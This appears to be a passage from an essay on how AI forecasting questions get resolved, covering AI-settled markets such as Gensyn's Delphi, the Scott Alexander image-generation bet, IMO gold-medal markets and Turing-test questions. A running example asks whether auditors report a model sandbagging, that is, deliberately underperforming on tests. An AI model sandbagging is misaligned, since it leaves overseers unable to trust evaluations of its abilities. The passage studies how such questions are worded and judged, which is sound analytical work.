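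With a fixed model, a forecaster could write several imaginary audit reports about sandbagging and see which ones produced a Yes. This would be quicker than studying a desk's past rulings and would work even for a new question. But the auditors and the developer could run the same experiment and choose their wording to get the result they wanted. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* acknowledges that models' mistakes follow patterns, such as favouring whichever account sounds more confident, and that people could learn to exploit them. A company may also withdraw the model before a question that runs for several years resolves, so the question writer would need a model that anyone can download and keep.

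Gensyn's proposal keeps people involved. A fixed model would give the first answer, and token holders could overturn it only with a supermajority. If the required share is α, someone who wants to overturn a correct answer needs α of the votes, while someone who wants to protect a wrong answer needs only a little more than 1 − α. Gensyn weights the ease of each attack by how often the chance to make it would arise. If the model's error rate is ε, the best threshold makes the two equal:

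(1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα, so α = 1 − ε.

By Gensyn's calculation, if the model is wrong 5% of the time, overturning its answer should take 95% of the votes. This would make it very hard for a few large holders to overturn a correct answer, but a group with just over 5% of the votes could protect a wrong one, and challenged answers are likely to be wrong more often than average. On the questions that split Kota's models, the error rate was 42%, so the formula gives a threshold of 58%, not far from an ordinary majority. The proposal therefore helps least when models disagree, which is when a judge is most needed. The calculation also assumes that there is a correct answer, and Gensyn acknowledges that the suit market depended on a judgement about style.

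### A market with no human appeal

Gensyn launched its own platform, Delphi, on 22 April 2026 (Gensyn, 2026). A market's creator chooses in advance the AI model that will settle it, and no person or company decides the outcome, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says creators also write the prompt, starting from a template for subjects such as politics or science. In earlier tests, Gensyn found that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement.

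Market creators can choose an open model that runs in a reproducible environment, so anyone can rerun it and check the answer. A rerun would expose an operator who had faked a result, but it wouldn't help a trader who thought the model had misread the question, because it would produce the same misreading. Gensyn's account of the platform describes no appeal to a person. People exercise their judgement before trading, when they write the prompt and choose the model. The creator also puts money into the market and keeps a position in it, so the person who writes the prompt can profit from the answer. Polymarket still leaves disputes to UMA's token holders.

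Kota's safeguard would probably not catch the sandbagging question. An agent told to be extremely literal will notice that the auditors wrote only "consistent with". Three such agents would very likely all answer No with high confidence, and the platform would accept that answer without human review, even though specialists might disagree sharply about it. The question's writer could prevent this by specifying when a person must decide. For example, the criteria could require the named desk to rule whenever an auditor's report raises possible sandbagging, however confident the models are. The models would still save the desk time by searching for such reports and listing the weak points in each possible answer.

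## What has happened when AI forecasts were disputed?

In the best-documented disputes over AI forecasts, people could usually see what the AI had done but disagreed about whether it met the forecast's terms. People write little about forecasts that resolved without dispute, so these cases can show how a procedure fails but not how often.

### Five prompts and a red basketball

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would soon follow complicated instructions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a request but confused the relationships between them. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut.

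Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, Alexander and his opponent would give the best available model five prompts, such as "Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball", and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge.

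Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen refused to draw people, so he had put robots in the prompts, and he passed its pictures for the cat, llama and basketball prompts. The basketball prompt called for a farmer, and the robot was recognisable as one mainly by its small hat, but he accepted it because robots hadn't been part of the original bet. In the same post he failed DALL-E 2 on that prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral rather than inside it. Both decisions are defensible, but his win depended on the lenient one.

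Alexander's commenters were furious. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to rate AI output, had his team score the pictures, and only the one of the cat passed. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander accepted this and agreed to wait until 2025.

Read literally, the terms did not allow an early win, because they required a test on 1 June 2025. But Alexander had treated the bet as being about what models could do *by* then, and Surge AI described it the same way. That reading makes the bet easier to win, since every new model is another attempt. Suppose each picture a model makes has a one in twenty chance of being right. Its chance of at least one correct picture in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and its chance of doing so on at least three of the five prompts is about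 32%. If three such models take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 69%. In 2022, another Google model, PARTI, just missed. It passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh picture, one too many.

The dispute then became a forecasting question. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) added the words "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", which made Chen the sole named judge. In January 2024 his team tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and passed DALL-E 3, the better of the two, on two of five prompts. The question resolved No when the community forecast for Yes was 90%, a Brier penalty of 0.81. Traders on prediction markets, one of whom called Chen an asshole, had put the chance of a win at 62%.

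Chen gave reasons for his ruling, which the 2019 council's members would not have had to do. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* goes through the prompts one at a time. For example, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" doesn't specify who is wearing the hat, but Chen's raters agreed that it was most likely the cat, and passed nine pictures out of ten. Forecasters could have known that he was strict, because in 2022 his team had passed one prompt where Alexander passed three. Anyone who forecast 90% probably considered how good the models would be but not how strictly Chen would judge them.

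*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scored Google's newer model at four out of five. Alexander, apparently looking at the same pictures, gave it three because the fox still had no lipstick. Either score would have been enough for him to win, but by the end of 2024 he couldn't reach Chen, the judge, for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

On 1 June 2025, by Alexander's count, GPT-4o got all five prompts right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Chen's raters had judged the colour of basketballs much more strictly, but that didn't affect the result this time because four correct prompts would also have been enough to win.

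If Alexander alone had resolved the bet, as the author of a Manifold market normally does, he would have collected in September 2022. The objections delayed the result by almost three years without changing it. They were still useful, because Alexander himself concluded that the judges had been right to fail the earlier models, which got some scenes right by coincidence. He could have taken the 2022 pictures to Gwern, the one judge both sides had accepted. Chen's team did careful work, but neither side had agreed in June to accept its verdict.

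Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, granted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet on the specifics. But he objected to the suggestion that image models had therefore mastered compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. Alexander himself had found that GPT-4o still couldn't get everything right when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven holding a key. In Gil's terms the bet was misaligned, at least for Marcus, and no judge could have settled what it was supposed to show.

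### One gold medal, several answers

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Google had arranged for the olympiad's own graders to mark its proofs, and the olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had its proofs graded without the olympiad's involvement, by three former medallists who each marked every proof and had to agree on the score.

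Many people had bet on this event, on questions with nearly identical headlines but different terms. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only that an AI "win Gold", and resolved Yes for mathematics. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) also required that people outside the company could run the model, and resolved No on 29 July. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open that August. Polymarket's market, whose terms and trades appear in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, named two outside challenges for AI systems as its source, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO). In its last trades, a No share cost 99.9 cents.

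| Question | What Yes required besides a gold score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, any AI | Nothing | Resolved Yes |
| Manifold, public AI | Outsiders able to run the model | Resolved No |
| Struct, on Polymarket | One of two named bodies shows that an AI has won its challenge | No at 99.9 cents in the last trades |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | Open-source system | Open in August 2025 |

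The two restrictive questions stated their restriction in the headline, but Polymarket's restriction came further down in its terms. Those terms began with "any AI gets a gold medal", so a trader who stopped reading there would have expected to be paid. The later terms relied on the Grand Challenge, which required a system that its makers had released openly before the olympiad began. Neither company had done that, so the challenge had no winner, regardless of what the olympiad's president said.

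Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had noticed this problem years earlier, while comparing olympiad forecasts with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging a claim true even when the technology existed. His comment appears in the description of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the largest of these markets, with about 2,900 traders.

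If Polymarket had named the olympiad's graders as its source, Google's result would have been enough for a Yes. Polymarket nevertheless used the same two bodies the next year, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. A Yes share in that market cost 82 cents in June 2026, so traders either expected one of the bodies to recognise a winner this time or hadn't read the full terms.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar clause, requiring verification by the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO prize. It wasn't clear whether both had to agree or one was enough. Before the contest, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* noticed that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another trader replied that the real-money markets were probably about an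 open-source AI. Averaging the prices to gauge AI's mathematical ability would have given 50%, a mix of forecasts for what were probably two different questions.

### The bet that two people would settle

The large Manifold market would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI built before one of the olympiads up to 2025 had won gold. Christiano had given such a win an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

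One Manifold trader kept coming back to the market and deciding not to bet, because everything would depend on whether "two random people" thought the test was fair. Requiring only one of the two to accept the result also makes a Yes resolution more likely. If each man has an independent 30% chance of accepting a doubtful result, the chance that at least one does is 51%.

Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), traders on Manifold disagreed about which year's contest counted. One argued that a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never been exposed to them. Another, who had bet 10,000 units of play money on No, replied by quoting the words "built before the IMO". Each thought his reading was the natural one. Christiano, the named judge, ended the argument with a short comment saying that he would judge on the 2025 olympiad alone.

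He later wrote a much longer statement, while the market stood at 45%. It set out what he would accept, case by case:

- A company could mark its own proofs, as long as its conclusion looked defensible, but a partly correct answer would earn nothing.
- The system had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. If a company wouldn't disclose the time and its system seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, he would assume that it had taken longer.
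- A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one, though a hundred companies could each make one attempt.
- If the attempt came within a week of the contest, he would assume that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems, unless there were clear signs of it.
- If the grading remained very uncertain, he would settle on his own probability that the answers deserved a gold.

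He doubted that the grading would ever be that uncertain, and he expected companies to grade their own proofs. OpenAI did, and announced the result right after the closing ceremony. Its researchers reported two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, so the result meets his terms, based on the published facts.

A stricter judge might have refused OpenAI's result. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a contestant's score depends heavily on the format. He said students would do far better if they had several days per problem, could work together, or had a team leader who submitted only their best answer and quietly withdrew the team if no answer was good enough. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. A resolver who followed Tao would have to ignore OpenAI's result, while one who followed Christiano could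 count it. The choice didn't matter much because Google's official result was also available, but it could have decided the market if OpenAI had been the only company to reach 35 points.

A Yes resolution on a loosely worded market may also be weaker evidence about AI than traders had hoped. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five IMO problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had managed. The same models might have missed gold in another year, because problem difficulty varies.

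### Tests that nobody runs

An AI might be able to pass a test that nobody gives it. Metaculus' *When will the first AGI be first developed and demonstrated?*, an early version of its question on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system that can do several things, including reliably pass "a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing test contest, in which judges conversed with a program and a person and tried to tell which was which.

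*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls the Turing test the hardest of the question's four conditions, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. It also notes that the contest no longer exists. The organisers last held it in 2019, in a very different format.

The question can still be resolved because the words "of the type" let a resolver accept an equivalent test. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the prize itself. It opened in September 2021, and its five forecasters' median was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous after about a month, probably because the contest had ended. It could not resolve as No, which would seem a more natural answer for a defunct prize, because it asked for a date.

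The escape clause requires somebody to decide which tests are equivalent. A similar problem arose on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which depends on a "high quality" Turing test. When researchers published a Turing test, traders praised the paper but rejected the test. One complained that the participants weren't very smart. Another applied a sensible but personal definition of "high quality", which required judges who were AI experts, human contestants with science doctorates, and hours for each interview.

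Another trader on the same Manifold market had sold his shares by March 2026. He had noticed that someone would have to choose to run the test, and that frontier developers train their models not to pass as human. The market might not resolve for years, until a less constrained model was available, even if the constrained ones became much more capable.

A delay in testing can shift a forecast by years. Suppose a system becomes able to pass in 2027, and each year after that there is a 20% chance that someone stages a good enough test. The chance that nobody has done so after three years is 0.8³, or 51%, and the average wait is five years. A forecaster who knew the exact date of the breakthrough should still give a median of about 2030. Readers who took that as the date the capability would arrive would be off by three years, and they couldn't tell from the published forecast.

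One way round this is to ask experts whether the system would pass. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took a similar approach, and was to resolve Yes if industry experts agreed that AI had met the Metaculus definition. One would-be bettor refused to take part because he thought industry experts were biased, and wanted a test that a system either passed or failed. He suggested a Turing test, which brings back the problem of who will run it. The market's main defect was that it named no experts and set no agreement threshold, so either side could have found a few experts to quote.

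### How many AI questions end without a score?

Some AI forecasting questions were never scored. Anthony's Metaculus question *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* asked whether a contest in language understanding would bring significant progress. It resolved as Ambiguous, with 72 forecasters and a community forecast of 33%. Metaculus administrators annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans* at making Metaculus forecasts when it had 185 forecasters and a community date of August 2032. Including the Loebner question, the three resolutions left 262 individual forecasting records unscored, though some people may have forecast on more than one question. A reader of Astral Codex Ten was disappointed that his favourite question of 2025, on an AI placing a Starbucks order, was annulled.

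Nobody appears to have published the share of all AI questions that end up Ambiguous or annulled, which would show how common these cases are. The 8% that Bosse and colleagues give for Metaculus covers every subject. Someone could get a useful estimate in a few days from a sample of 200 AI questions. A rate of 8% would produce about 16 Ambiguous or annulled questions, give or take four, and double that rate would produce about 32. It would be best to count the two outcomes together, since Metaculus hasn't always separated them. The count would also need to include long-overdue questions, because a question that is never resolved also leaves its forecasters without a score.

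Even a complete count of cancelled questions would leave out most of what went wrong with the olympiad markets. Polymarket's traders were almost certain of a No, which is an ordinary result and would not count as a cancellation.

### A judge who settles on a probability

Christiano planned to settle at his own probability if the grading was too uncertain, a default that the large platforms rarely use. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* relied on it more heavily. If nobody had shown that an AI could beat the community by the end of 2025, and no negative result had come out in the last quarter, the market would pay out at its creator's probability that this was possible. The creator defined "possible" fairly tightly, as what one engineer could achieve in four months with existing AI, and promised not to bet.

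This resembles how the 2019 founders handled the Othello question, where they also substituted a judgement about feasibility for an experiment that nobody had run. Its advantage over annulment is that people who studied the technology still get a score. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters stayed well ahead of the bots in four quarterly tournaments, and that most claims of parity come from tests on questions that had already resolved. But competing against professionals is different from competing against the wider community, so someone still had to judge how much that evidence mattered.

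The market price, which was 51% in December 2025, is harder to interpret than an ordinary probability. Traders might have expected a 20% chance of a successful demonstration, a 10% chance of a negative result, and a credence of about 44% otherwise, which gives 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.44, or 51%. They might equally have expected no evidence to emerge and the creator to remain undecided.

Resolving unclear cases at a judge's probability works surprisingly well, though, as a default for hidden events. In the earlier invented example of a thousand questions, 194 resolve Yes on the evidence, and the event happened in 120 of the 246 unclear cases. A well-calibrated judge would give those unclear cases 49% on average. The best forecast is (194 + 120)/1,000, or 31.4%, close to the true 30%. For a 5% event it is 6.9%, compared with 14.5% under an even split, and for a 60% event it is 60.8%, compared with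 36.8% under default No. The small excess over the true rate comes from false declarations.

The judge needs to be calibrated. A judge who gave 80% to every unclear case would raise the best forecast from 31.4% to 39%, and no later fact would show that he was wrong. A single judge with a stake in the debate is therefore a bad choice.

For the sandbagging question, the desk should still settle the meaning of "told" and the list of recognised auditors at the start, as Christiano settled the olympiad year, rather than put a probability on them. If the writer also changed the question from what auditors report to what the model did, the desk might never establish the answer. Suppose it read the test records and thought it 60% likely that the model had underperformed on purpose. If the question settled at 60%, Ben's forecast of 60% would have a penalty of zero and Ana's forecast of 20% a penalty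 of 0.16. If it defaulted to No, Ana would beat Ben by 0.32.
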